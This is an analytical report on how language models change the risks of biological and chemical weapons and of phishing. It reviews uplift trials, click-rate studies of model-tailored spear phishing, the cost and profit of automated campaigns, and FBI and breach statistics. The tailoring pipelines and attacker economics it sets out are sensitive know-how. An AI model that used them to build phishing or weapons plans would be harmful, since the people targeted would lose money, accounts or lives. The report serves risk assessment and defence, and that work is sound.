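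Jia and colleagues are more convincing about policy than about amateurs. Many people already have laboratory training, so governments need other defences even if beginners rarely succeed. This argument would hold even if language models didn't exist, and Jia and colleagues leave the question of how AI changes the barriers to a later piece.

### What could written advice change?

A text-based assistant could help most with finding a method, choosing between options and working out why something failed. These tasks depend on information and judgement, and the mistakes Rodriguez and colleagues found were mostly of this kind. When troubleshooting, the assistant depends on what the user notices and reports, although photographs and video could reduce that problem.

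Advice can't replace practice, but it can help people choose what to practise and avoid some failed attempts. Lack of dexterity therefore delays people more than it permanently stops them, at least for basic techniques. The delay still matters, because a longer project costs more and gives others more time to notice it.

A secret project with a 3% chance each month of being discovered or abandoned would have about a 48% chance of lasting two years and a 69% chance of lasting one. A model that cut the time needed from two years to one would therefore make the project more likely to survive, even if it gave no advice about secrecy. Such projects can easily be interrupted. In 1990, after police arrested three Aum Shinrikyo leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult dismantled its weapons facilities because it feared a raid.

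Written advice helps much less with controlled materials, money and equipment. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduces a set of test questions about dangerous knowledge, gives two reasons these obstacles may weaken. Automation and outsourcing may make equipment and practical skill easier to obtain, and some kinds of knowledge help people get around restrictions on materials. Automation and outsourcing are a reason to expect the barrier to fall even if models stop improving. How much knowledge helps people get around restrictions depends partly on how well suppliers check their customers, including by screening DNA orders.

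A model could also affect how many people try to make these weapons. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that the group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. An encouraging chatbot might have the same effect, even on people it couldn't help to succeed. Montgomery suggested at the roundtable that it might be better to let such groups waste their efforts on weapons that won't work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagreed, partly because something unachievable in one setting may be achievable in another. Her objection is stronger if the group gets its advice from models that improve every few months.

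Philip Egert, another reviewer, pointed out that terrorists also compare the difficulty of a biological weapon with that of simpler attacks. A model would have to make biological attacks much easier before they became the obvious choice for a group that mainly wanted quick results.

### How the four types of weapon differ

Hands-on knowledge matters most for biological weapons, so the debate only partly applies to the other three types. The table gives a rough judgement based on the history above and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026).

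| Type of weapon | Main barrier | What written advice could change |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Handling living material and spreading it effectively | A lot of the planning and troubleshooting, less of the practical work |
| Chemical | Producing enough for a large attack without detection | A good deal for someone with training in chemistry |
| Radiological | Getting radioactive material | Little |
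| Nuclear | Getting enriched uranium or plutonium, and running a large organisation | Little |

Anthropic reasons similarly. It left radiological and nuclear weapons out of its main analysis because access to materials limits attackers more than knowledge does, although it is working with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks. It ranks chemical weapons below biological ones because an attacker would probably need many chemical attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, and each would give the authorities a chance to intervene. For smaller attacks that kill tens of people, Aum Shinrikyo's record suggests that chemical weapons may be the more realistic danger.

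Nearly all public uplift trials concern biology. Anthropic's report has a table of test results for "chemical and biological weapons capabilities", with five rows, all about biology. In the only controlled trial in the table, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% with Claude Opus 4 and the control group scored 25%, but every plan still contained critical failures. The report has no equivalent scores for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's later chemical results, for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, come from very small groups.

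The shortage of chemical trials matters more than the shortage of nuclear ones. A model can't supply enriched uranium, so even if a nuclear trial found large gains in planning, those gains might change the practical risk very little. In chemistry, good instructions may take a trained person further, and the existing chemical trials are too small to show how much a model would help.

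## Do people fall for phishing more often when a model writes it?

People click more often on phishing emails a model has tailored to them than on generic ones. The model's wording seems to matter much less, because untailored emails get similar click rates whether a model or a competent person writes them. The evidence is mixed on whether models can tailor emails as well as skilled humans. In a small trial, both got the same click rate, but in a much larger one, an experienced researcher got more than twice the model's rate.

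### Two small trials with volunteers

The first trial used GPT-4 in 2023, so it is mainly of historical interest. In *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues emailed 112 volunteers from in and around universities. Each person got one of four emails, all offering a gift card for the same coffee chain. The control group got an existing phishing email. The other three groups got one written by GPT-4, by people following expert rules for making a deceptive message credible and relevant, or by people and GPT-4 together.

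| Who wrote the email | Click rate, everyone | Click rate, active participants only |
|---|---|---|
| Existing phishing email | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| People following expert rules | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4 and people together | 43% | 81% |

Only 77 of the 112 people answered the follow-up emails, so the researchers calculated each rate twice. The right-hand column leaves out anyone who neither clicked nor replied, since they may never have seen the email. Leaving them out changes the results most for the joint emails, which did much worse than the human-written ones among all participants but slightly better among the active ones.

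The human-written email did better than GPT-4's on both counts. With about 28 people per group, a gap of 39 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the human-written email had a logo, the recipient's name and the name of their university, while GPT-4's didn't mention the university. The experts' lead therefore reflects better tailoring and design as well as better writing.

All four click rates are high for phishing. The participants had agreed to receive marketing emails and expected a gift card for taking part. Anyone who didn't click got the same email again three days later. These conditions applied to every group, so they affect the comparison between groups less than they affect the rates.

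Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people in a similar way for the second trial, reported in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*. The paper came out in 2026, but the emails date from 2024. This time they built software that searched the web for each person, wrote a profile and sent a tailored email, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet doing the writing. In one group the software worked alone, and in another a human could correct the profile or the email.

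| Type of email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated | 54% |
| Automated, with a human assisting | 56% |

Each group had only 24 to 26 people. For a click rate of 54% in a group of 25, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.195, or about 20 percentage points

The true rate for the automated emails could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 74%. The margin of error on the difference between two such groups is wider, about 28 points. So the trial can't show that the model was as good as the experts, because a large advantage for either side would also fit the data.

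The automated emails' lead over ordinary phishing is much better supported. They led by about 42 points, and by about 20 points even at the low end of the interval.

A formatting mistake makes the tie with the experts harder to interpret. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link covered a large block of text instead of a few words. Eight of the 11 people who received those emails clicked, compared with five of the 13 who got a correctly formatted one. Counting only the correct emails would lower the experts' click rate to 38% and put the model ahead. With so few recipients, the difference may be due to chance, but the mistake is another reason not to rely on an exact tie.

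*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, adds that only 60 of the 101 participants clicked or claimed their reward within a week. Some of the others probably don't check their email often, so the click rates among people who saw the emails may be higher than those in the table.

Between the two trials, about a year apart, the experts' lead over the model shrank from 39 percentage points to zero among all participants, but better models can't explain all of that change. The click rate for the model's emails rose by 24 points, from 30% to 54%, while the rate for the experts' emails fell by 15 points, from 69% to 54%. The researchers also changed the topic of the emails, the model and the amount of tailoring.

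The security-training company Hoxhunt claims that AI overtook its human testers at phishing in 2025. This fits the direction of the two trials, but Hoxhunt sells protection against phishing and benefits when customers worry about AI.

### A field trial on university staff

Czybik and colleagues tested many more people, and under more realistic conditions. They emailed 7,741 employees of a German university, including researchers, administrators and technicians, none of whom had volunteered. The university had told staff a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming, but they didn't know exactly when it would happen or what the emails would look like.

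The researchers found public information linked to the email addresses of 4,010 employees. Most of them got an email that a model had tailored to them using web search results. A researcher with expertise in phishing wrote individual emails to another 100, chosen at random. Everyone else got one of two generic emails, a template written by a person or a message written by GPT-4o.

| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
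|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, model-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by a model | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper reports a click rate of 10.0% for the model-personalised emails, based on the 3,310 emails sent. Dividing by the number delivered, as the paper does for the other types, gives 10.4%. The two generic emails together had a click rate of 3.9%.

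Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation made people 2.74 times as likely to click. The averages give slightly lower ratios, since 10.0% divided by 3.9% is about 2.6 and 10.4% divided by 3.9% is about 2.7. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but adding the 99 human-personalised emails to the model's gives 354 clicks on 3,276 emails, or 10.8%, which is 2.74 times the generic rate. The headline figure for the model therefore appears to include a few very successful emails by a human.

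A more important problem is that the groups contained different kinds of people. The 3,731 employees without public information could only get generic emails, and they clicked on 3.6% of those delivered. Some of them may have rarely used their accounts. To check for this kind of bias, the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people with public information, who clicked on 5.9% of the emails they received.

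The fairest comparison is therefore between click rates of 10.4% with personalisation by a model and 5.9% without it, among people the model could have targeted either way. The risk ratio is about 1.8, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.25 to 2.5. Personalisation clearly increased clicks, but probably came closer to doubling than tripling them.

The ratio also depends on which generic email is used. In two exercises at the same university in 2024, generic emails had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%. Those exercises targeted different groups of staff, so the rates aren't directly comparable with the later ones, but they show that click rates for generic emails can vary.

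### More information didn't mean more clicks

The researchers divided the people with public information into three groups by the length of the profile the model wrote about them. Those with the longest profiles were the least likely to click on a personalised email. The table compares the people in each group who got personalised emails with those who got generic ones.

| Length of profile | Generic emails | Personalised by a model | Risk ratio |
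|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5.5% | 12.7% | 2.3 |
| Medium | 6.6% | 12.1% | 1.8 |
| Long | 5.5% | 6.3% | 1.2 |

Only about 180 people in each row got generic emails, so the ratios are imprecise. Still, personalisation seems to have helped very little with the people the model had the most information about.

Czybik and colleagues think the model handled short profiles better because it repeated the facts when it had only a few, but paraphrased them and became less faithful to them when it had many. This is plausible, but the measured differences are small. The median email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% in a shorter one, a difference that hardly seems enough to halve the click rate.

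Another possible explanation is that people with long profiles were wary of this kind of message. Most of the personalised emails were about academic matters such as conferences and collaborations, and well-known academics probably get a lot of unwanted email about those. General caution about email is a less likely explanation, because people with long profiles clicked on generic emails about as often as people with short profiles did.

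### Why one trial found a tie with humans and the other didn't

In the field trial, the human's emails had a click rate of 24.2%, with an interval of about 16% to 33%. Even the low end is well above the model's 10.4%. The researcher used the same kind of public information and the same fictional senders as the model. They spent at most seven minutes on each person, so days of research into each target can't explain the difference.

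The two trials had different human baselines. In Heiding's second trial, the experts tied with the model, but they wrote one email for everyone in their group while the model wrote a separate email for each person. In the field trial, both the human and the model tailored every email, and the human won easily. If the experts in the smaller trial had also tailored each email, they might have beaten the model too.

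The models also differed. Heiding and colleagues used leading commercial models of 2024, which could keep searching until they had found enough about a person. Czybik and colleagues used small models on their own hardware, partly because of the university's privacy rules and partly to imitate an attacker who wants to avoid leaving records with a company. Those models worked from the first five search results. ChatGPT wrote better profiles when the researchers tried it on a few people who had consented. A stronger model would probably have narrowed the gap with the human, but the trial can't show by how much.

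Click rates were so much higher in one trial mostly because the recipients were different. Heiding's volunteers expected emails related to the study and had told the researchers their field and where they studied or worked, which made it easy for the software to find the right person. The university staff were at work, had received training and had just been told to delete anything suspicious. But within each trial, the human-written and model-written emails went to the same kind of people, so this difference is less likely to explain why the human-written emails did better in only one trial.

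The results may not conflict. The human's lead of about 14 points in the field trial is well within the smaller trial's 28-point margin. The gains over ordinary phishing also overlap. In Heiding's second trial, people were 4.7 times as likely to click on an automated email as on an ordinary one, but the interval runs from about 1.5 to 14, which includes the field trial's 1.8.

The human in the field trial was also a single senior security researcher. Someone with less experience might have done no better than the model. The result shows that a skilled person can still beat a small model, but not that people in general can.

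### Large trials of untailored emails

Other researchers have compared human and model writing in emails that weren't tailored to individuals. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested 9,129 employees of a large university, including student workers. Lateral phishing emails appear to come from inside the recipient's own organisation. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails from the same instructions. The researchers then made small changes to the professional's emails so that each pair matched in sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalisation, while keeping each author's style.

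| Apparent sender and topic | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's supervisor, about training | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| The university, about a coming event | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| An unfamiliar colleague, about a job | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| All three | 10.9% | 12.2% |

The model did clearly better with the email about an event, while the other two pairs were almost equal. The paper marks the overall difference as statistically significant, but its test statistic of 1.84 corresponds to a two-sided P value of about 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. At most, the overall result suggests a small advantage for the model.

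The sender and topic of an email mattered much more than its author. People were more than four times as likely to click on an email from their supervisor as on one from an unfamiliar colleague, and about ten times as likely to enter data on the linked page (10.9% against 1.1%). In a survey of people who had entered data, respondents agreed most strongly that the internal email address had influenced them. They agreed almost as strongly about the email's relevance, and less strongly about its urgency. But only 34 of the 463 people surveyed replied, so these results are a rough guide.

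The trial had more than 9,000 recipients but only six emails. Each author wrote one email per topic, and about 1,500 people received each email. The trial can therefore measure very precisely how well those six emails worked, but it is much weaker evidence of how models compare with professional writers in general, because the professional might have written a better email about the event on another day. A trial with 100 emails from each author and 50 recipients per email would test the general comparison better with about the same number of people.

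Weinz and colleagues (2025) ran an even larger trial, with 36,699 recipients in three organisations. According to a summary by Czybik and colleagues, click rates for model-written emails exceeded 30% in some cases, particularly at smaller companies, and the emails sometimes did better than traditional phishing. This fits Bethany's finding that a model can match human writing and occasionally beat it. The high rates at some companies are another sign that click rates from different organisations aren't directly comparable.

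### Is it the writing or the tailoring?

A model could make phishing more effective by writing more fluently than the attacker, with fewer mistakes and a more convincing tone, or by tailoring the message to the recipient. People often confuse these effects because a good tailored email is also fluent. Comparing the trials by how much each writer tailored the emails helps separate the two effects.

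| Trial | Human-written | Model-written | Tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, first trial | 69% | 30% | More in the human's email |
| Heiding and colleagues, second trial | 54% | 54% | More in the model's emails |
| Bethany and colleagues | 10.9% | 12.2% | Little, and matched |
| Czybik and colleagues, generic emails | 4.1% | 3.7% | None |
| Czybik and colleagues, personalised emails | 24.2% | 10.4% | Individual for both |

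Click rates were close when neither the human nor the model tailored the email to individuals, which suggests that a model's fluency gives it little advantage over someone who already writes well. The generic emails in the German trial are weaker evidence for this than Bethany's. One was about a password and the other about a survey, so a better topic could have hidden a difference in writing quality.

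In the German trial, tailoring the emails made a larger difference than having a model write the generic ones. Among people with public information, the click rate was 6.8% for model-written generic emails and 10.4% for personalised ones. Both kinds were written by models, though different ones, so most of the gain probably came from the tailoring.

Polish may also matter less than many people assume. The link in Heiding's second trial was obviously badly formatted, but this didn't visibly reduce the click rate, and only one participant mentioned it. If the sender and the offer seem plausible, many recipients may not look closely at the rest.

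In *Engineered Persuasion* (September 2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues examine tailoring more directly. They recruited 180 working adults in the United States and asked them about their jobs. GPT-4o then wrote up to eight phishing emails for each person, using increasing amounts of this information. Because the same model wrote every email, a change of author can't explain differences between the levels of tailoring.

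| Information available to the model | Share who said they would click |
|---|---|
| Workplace | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 36.3% |
| Also a colleague and a shared project | 43.0% |

Only the last level was clearly better than the first. Its odds ratio was 2.29 (interval 1.52 to 3.43), but its risk ratio was only about 1.35. A name and a job title, which are often easy to find, seem to have added little. Details about the colleague and the project made more difference, but an attacker may have trouble finding them.

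The participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing and said what they would do, so the percentages are not click rates. Knowing that a message is fake may make people more suspicious than they would be at work, or more willing to say they would click because nothing bad can happen. The comparison between levels is more reliable than the percentages because every participant judged emails at all four levels under the same conditions.

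Personal details could also backfire. When participants explained their judgements, about a third of their comments on personalisation were negative, usually because a detail was wrong, vague or didn't fit their job. Slightly more of their comments on style were negative than positive, and some participants found the writing too friendly or too formulaic. So fluent writing can count against an email if it doesn't sound like the recipient's workplace.

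This may help explain why longer profiles didn't help in the German trial. Francia and colleagues got their facts from the participants, so the facts were probably correct and up to date. Czybik and colleagues got theirs from web pages, and their models sometimes mixed up people with similar names. A longer web profile gives a model more chances to include something wrong or irrelevant. Two accurate facts about someone's current work may be more useful than a page about their past activities.

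Tailoring may also affect what people do when they don't click. As the emails became more personal, participants who wouldn't click were less likely to say they would report the email and more likely to say they would just delete it. Across all responses, the share choosing to report fell from about 25% at the lowest level of tailoring to about 16% at the highest. If people behave like this at work, a security team would get fewer warnings about a tailored attack and might take longer to protect other staff.

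### How much would a beginner gain?

None of these results directly measures uplift for a novice. Researchers would need to have beginners write phishing emails with and without a model, then compare the click rates. Instead, Heiding, Czybik and Bethany compared models with experts, a communications professional or existing phishing emails. The comparison with professionals probably understates what a poor writer would gain, since matching a professional would be a large improvement for them. This could matter most for people writing in a foreign language, whom none of the three studies included.

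A beginner doesn't have to write well to send a decent phishing email, because they can copy one. The human-written generic email in the German trial was adapted from an existing template, and it did about as well as the one GPT-4o wrote. The risk ratio for the model-written email was 0.9 (interval about 0.7 to 1.3). Someone who already has a good template would probably not get many more clicks by asking a chatbot for another generic email.

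A beginner would gain more from tailoring, which takes research and judgement as well as writing. In Heiding's second trial, the click rate was 56% when a human checked the profiles and emails and 54% without those checks. The human changed the text of about half the emails, usually by no more than a few words. This suggests that operating the software takes little skill. However, the researchers had built and tuned it themselves, and a beginner with an ordinary chatbot would have to do much of the software's work by hand.

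Both trials of tailored emails used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may not gain much from better prose, because GPT-4 already matched a professional writer in most of Bethany's comparisons. They have more room to improve in choosing which facts to use. In the German trial, the researcher used much the same information from web pages as the model did and got more than twice the click rate. A model that used those facts as well as the researcher could therefore more than double its click rate without finding any new information.

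### What click rates leave out

The universities in both large trials let the test emails bypass their spam filters, so the click rates don't account for emails that filters would have blocked. At Bethany's university, filters had caught 18,693 phishing attempts over 60 days and missed 934, or about 5% of the total.

Tailored emails may get past spam filters more often. The German university's filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails that Czybik and colleagues tested against it. In Heiding's second trial, email providers' filters blocked several old phishing emails during piloting but none of the model-written ones. The researchers replaced or edited the blocked emails, so the 12% click rate for ordinary phishing comes from a message that filters would accept.

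An advantage in getting past filters could matter more than the higher click rate. Suppose filters let through 5% of generic emails and 20% of tailored ones, and the click rates are 5.9% and 10.4%. Out of 10,000 emails of each kind, the generic ones would get about 30 clicks and the tailored ones about 208. The risk ratio would be about 7, compared with 1.8 from the click rates alone. The 20% is an assumption, and test emails may get through more easily than real attacks, because filters also check for links and senders with a bad reputation. Still, a trial that bypasses the filter could greatly understate the effect on victims.

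The trials also differ in whether they tracked what people did after clicking. In Bethany's trial, 44% of those who clicked entered data. The overall rates of data entry were 5.4% for the model's emails and 4.8% for the professional's, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Heiding and Czybik measured only clicks. A tailored email might make people trust the next page more, but it might also attract curious people who leave when the page asks for a password.

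## Does AI-written phishing make attacks cheaper and losses larger?

Language models have made tailored phishing much cheaper to produce. It isn't clear whether they have increased losses, because crime and breach figures can't reliably show which emails a model wrote. The trials also don't establish how much an unskilled sender gains, since they compare recipients of different emails, not senders with different tools.

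### What tailoring costs

Hazell argued in 2023 that attacks on ordinary people would become profitable if tailoring phishing messages to each target cost almost nothing. This could be true even if a model wrote no better than a person. Later trials provide figures for testing the argument.

Czybik and colleagues estimate that their 4,010 personalised emails cost about $120 to produce, or $0.03 each. They spent $20 on web searches, and the computing would have cost roughly $100 at a rental price of $2 an hour. The table combines this cost with the click rates from their field trial to show the expected results of 1,000 delivered emails. It uses click rates only for people with public information.

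| Type of email | Clicks per 1,000 | Cost of tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 59 | None |
| Personalised by a model | 104 | $30 |
| Personalised by a human | 242 | 117 hours of work |

The model adds 45 clicks for $30, or about 67 cents per extra click. The human adds 183 clicks but needs seven minutes per email. At the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, that work would cost about $4,000, or $22 per extra click. At a global average wage of $2.25, it would cost about $260, or $1.43 per extra click. The model is therefore much cheaper per extra click than American labour, but it still costs about half as much as labour at $2.25 an hour, a wage that few people with a senior security researcher's skills would accept.

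One person working full-time would need almost 12 weeks to write to all 4,010 people, while the software took about two days on a single graphics processor.

Even so, generic emails can be the cheaper way to get a click. Heiding and colleagues estimate that sending an email costs about one cent, because spam filters learn to block overused domains and the sender has to buy new ones. With that cent included, each click costs about 17 cents with generic emails and 38 cents with personalised ones. An attacker with an unlimited supply of addresses could send more generic emails instead of personalising them. Personalising makes more sense when the number of targets is limited, as with the staff of one company, or when filters stop many of the generic emails.

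### An estimate of the attacker's profit

Heiding and colleagues go further and estimate what a phisher would earn per hour:

profit per hour = emails per hour × (click rate × chance that a click pays × payoff − cost per email) − hourly wage

The wage represents what the phisher could have earned in an ordinary job. The payoff is $136 per successful attack, an industry estimate. The researchers found no credible figure for the chance that a click leads to a successful attack, so they used one from legitimate online marketing, where a median of 2.35% of clicks lead to a sale. The table gives their results for that median.

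| Method | Minutes per email | Profit per hour, US wage | Profit per hour, global average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 15 | −$33.10 | −$0.80 |
| Human experts | 30 | −$31.10 | $1.20 |
| Fully automated | 1 | $65.70 | $98.00 |
| Automated, with a human assisting | 4.4 | $7.40 | $39.70 |

The paper concludes that automation can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that an ordinary phishing email takes 15 minutes per recipient and an automated one takes one minute. Real senders of ordinary phishing send everyone the same text, so they don't spend 15 minutes on each recipient. If each ordinary email also took one minute, ordinary phishing would earn about $19 an hour at the global wage. Automated phishing would then be about five times as profitable, which is close to the ratio of the click rates.

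The figures for human experts have a similar problem. In the trial, the experts wrote one email for everyone in their group, but the calculation assumes they spend 30 minutes on each recipient. Heiding and colleagues argue that a single email would work less well on a larger and more varied audience. That may be true, but the calculation combines the cost of tailoring an email to each person with the click rate of an email that wasn't tailored that way.

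The click rates also come from volunteers who expected emails related to the study. If the click rate were the field trial's 10.4% instead of 54%, the profit from automated phishing would fall from $98 to about $15 an hour at the global wage, and become a loss at the American wage. Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the software takes 260 hours and costs about $16,000, which an attacker would recover after targeting 9,878 people. At the lower click rate, the attacker would need to target about 66,000. Someone who got ready-made software would avoid most of the development cost.

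Under the same assumptions, a person who got the field trial's 24.2% click rate at seven minutes per email would earn about $4 an hour at the global wage, compared with $15 for the model. The model gets fewer than half as many clicks per email but sends seven times as many emails. This still supports Hazell's argument, even for a model that writes worse than a skilled person.

Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison leaves out the work of turning a click into money. They also note that the large profits may not last once people adapt. If tailored emails became common, recipients would probably trust them less.

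### How much does an unskilled sender gain?

The phishing trials can't show whether language models lower the skill barrier, because skilled researchers chose the models, wrote the instructions and set up the sending. The time savings also apply to skilled people. Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes per target to do the research and writing by hand, but they timed themselves on only four targets and were trying to imitate experienced phishers.

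In a trial of senders, researchers would randomly give some beginners a model and others only the internet, then ask each to write phishing emails to a group of people taking part in phishing training. The researchers would check every email before it went out, and record how long the work took and how many recipients clicked. The internet-only group could copy old phishing emails and use translation software, as real beginners can.

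Such a trial would need more recipients than the existing ones because people who get emails from the same sender aren't independent. One bad writer could lower the click rate for a hundred people at once. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number of recipients by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of recipients per sender and ρ measures how similar their responses are, from 0 (no more alike than those of strangers) to 1 (identical). By the approximation used earlier, a trial needs about 580 independent recipients per group to detect a rise in the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4%. With 100 recipients per sender and an assumed ρ of 0.05, this becomes about 3,400 recipients, or 35 senders, per group. That is smaller than the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues in terms of participants, and the emails would cost very little.

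Fluent writing in a foreign language is probably the clearest example of a skill that a model can replace. In the field trial, GPT-4o wrote the generic email in both English and German, and it got about as many clicks as a template written by a person. A sender who knew no German could have generated the same text, but the researchers picked the best of several drafts, which such a sender might have struggled to do.

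For a single email, the gain over older tools may be small, since criminals could already copy a template or use machine translation. A model could help more with the conversation that follows, because a template can't answer an unexpected question. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes investment scammers using AI to hold thousands of conversations that differ from victim to victim. It attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficking victims to do the work. Many of those workers presumably write to Americans in a second language. A trial that measures only clicks on one email would miss any help AI gives them with later messages.

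### From a click to a loss

Most clicks on phishing links don't cost the victim any money. If the attacker is after a password, the victim still has to type it in. The attacker then has to get past any extra login check, find something worth stealing and turn it into money.

In Bethany and colleagues' trial, 44% of the people who clicked entered data. If the same share entered a password, 1,000 generic emails would yield about 26 passwords and 1,000 personalised ones about 46. If an extra login check blocked nine out of ten attempts, the attacker could get into about three accounts with the generic emails and five with the personalised ones. Personalised emails would still yield about 1.8 times as many accounts, but the difference would shrink from 45 clicks to two accounts.

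These checks are often missing. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) analysed companies that supply software and services to other organisations. Only 23% of them had fixed every missing or improperly secured extra login check on their cloud accounts.

Some attacks don't need a password. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager, supplier or lawyer, or takes over a real account, and asks someone to send a payment to the wrong account. The main obstacles are a colleague who phones to confirm the request and a bank that stops the transfer. In 2025 a city government in Oregon nearly lost more than $6 million this way. The email worked, but the banks were able to recall the money because the FBI had already flagged the receiving account over an earlier fraud.

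The FBI tried to freeze payments in 3,900 fraud cases in 2025 and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved, or 58%. Victims had to report these cases quickly, so the success rate for fraud in general is surely much lower. The frozen money equaled only about 3% of all losses reported that year.

### What the FBI's figures show

In 2025 the FBI received about a million complaints of internet crime, with losses of $20.9 billion. It labels a complaint "AI related" if it refers to artificial intelligence.

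| Type of complaint | Number mentioning AI | Share of complaints | Losses in those complaints | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10 million | 4.8% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million | 7.3% |

These shares measure how often victims mention AI, which could be very different from how often criminals use it. Someone who gets a well-written email usually can't tell whether AI wrote it, so the figures for phishing are probably too low. But victims might also wrongly suspect AI, or mention it because the scam offered a fake investment in an AI company.

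Victims lost more than $8 billion to investment scams overall, compared with the $632 million linked to AI. The FBI suggests this gap means that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved. That may be true, but the gap would also exist if most of the scams hadn't used AI.

Trends in total losses avoid the problem of identifying AI, but they don't show an obvious effect on email fraud either.

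| Year | Phishing and spoofing complaints | Losses to business email compromise | All losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 298,878 | $2.95 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2024 | 193,407 | $2.77 billion | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | 191,561 | $3.05 billion | $20.9 billion |

Phishing complaints fell by about a third over two years, while losses to business email compromise rose by 3%. Investment fraud accounted for about half of the growth in total losses. Models may have contributed to that growth by helping scammers carry on long conversations with victims, but we can't tell from the totals how much was due to models and how much to more scammers or higher cryptocurrency prices.

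Complaint counts also depend on who reports and how. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose about seventeenfold, from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while the total fell. Changes in reporting probably explain much of this rise, for instance if more people gave their age, and may partly explain the fall in the total. The FBI also gives each complaint only one crime type, so a phishing email that leads to a larger fraud may be counted as another type.

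A real effect could easily be too small to see in these figures. If criminals used models to tailor 10% of their phishing emails, and tailoring multiplied clicks on those emails by 1.8, total clicks would rise by 8%. Losses to business email compromise fell by 6% one year and rose by 10% the next, so a change of that size wouldn't stand out. The figures are better evidence against a very large effect, such as a doubling of losses from email fraud.

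### What breach data and surveys can show

Verizon analysed more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches, mostly from 2025. Attackers got in through phishing in 16% of them, the same share as the year before. The summary of Verizon's report doesn't give the share of breaches due to AI. Phishing could still have increased, because its share would stay the same if other kinds of attack grew equally fast.

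*Findings from the 2026 Verizon DBIR that should shape your defenses*, an article by Decarne for the email-security company Mimecast, reports that Verizon found no measurable rise in the success of phishing against organisations, although attackers were using more AI-written text. Decarne calls this a lag and expects success rates to rise later. Another explanation is that criminals mostly use models to write emails they would have sent anyway, which would save them time without increasing the number of victims. The company DomainTools notes that in Verizon's previous report, the use of machine-generated text in malicious emails had doubled in two years. That doubling is weak evidence of harm unless we know the starting share and whether the new emails replaced equally effective ones.

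Some of Verizon's findings on how attackers use AI come from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Because every account in the sample used AI, the data can't show what share of all attackers use it. Four fifths of the accounts had misused Claude Code, a tool for writing software, so the sample probably contains few people who only wanted help with an email. Phishing became 8.6% less common in the second half of the period, as users moved towards work inside networks they had already entered. The shift could reflect a change in what criminals wanted or in which accounts Anthropic caught.

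Surveys give much higher figures than the FBI's 2.2%. In IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated*, more than one in four organisations worldwide reported AI-generated attacks. The two figures are compatible because an organisation that faces thousands of attacks needs to notice only one involving AI to answer yes. Fake voices and videos were the most common type, at 45%, while phishing made up 17%. Part of that difference may arise because a faked video of a manager is easier to recognise as AI than a well-written email.

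Other widely repeated numbers go back to small trials. The 54% click rate for AI-written phishing that people often credit to Microsoft likely comes from a trial by Heiding and colleagues, in which fully automated emails sent to only about 25 volunteers got exactly that rate. The match isn't proof, but unless Microsoft has measured the rate itself, the two figures should count as a single result.

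## What does building a model into someone's work add?

Building a model into a sequence of steps can help people get better results from it even when the model doesn't change. The best evidence comes from medicine. No published trial appears to have measured the effect for weapons-related work or phishing. For those, the argument relies on how much of a model's ability users fail to use, and on the misuse companies have seen.

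### Three gaps

Three subtractions help to separate what the model, the user and the tool contribute:

uplift = person with the model − person without it

unused ability = model alone − person with the model

integration gain = person with an integrated tool − person with a chat window

An integrated tool might read the user's files, prompt the user for missing information or carry out some of the steps itself. All the scores have to come from the same task and marking scheme. To measure the gain from integration, researchers also have to use the same model in both tools, because otherwise a better model could explain the difference.

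The scores in this example are invented.

| Who does the task | Invented score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Person with the internet only | 20 |
| Person with a chat window | 45 |
| Person with the same model in an integrated tool | 60 |
| Model alone | 70 |

The chat window gives 45 − 20 = 25 points of uplift and leaves 70 − 45 = 25 points of the model's ability unused. Integrating the model adds 60 − 45 = 15 points, which raises the uplift to 40 points and reduces the unused ability to 10.

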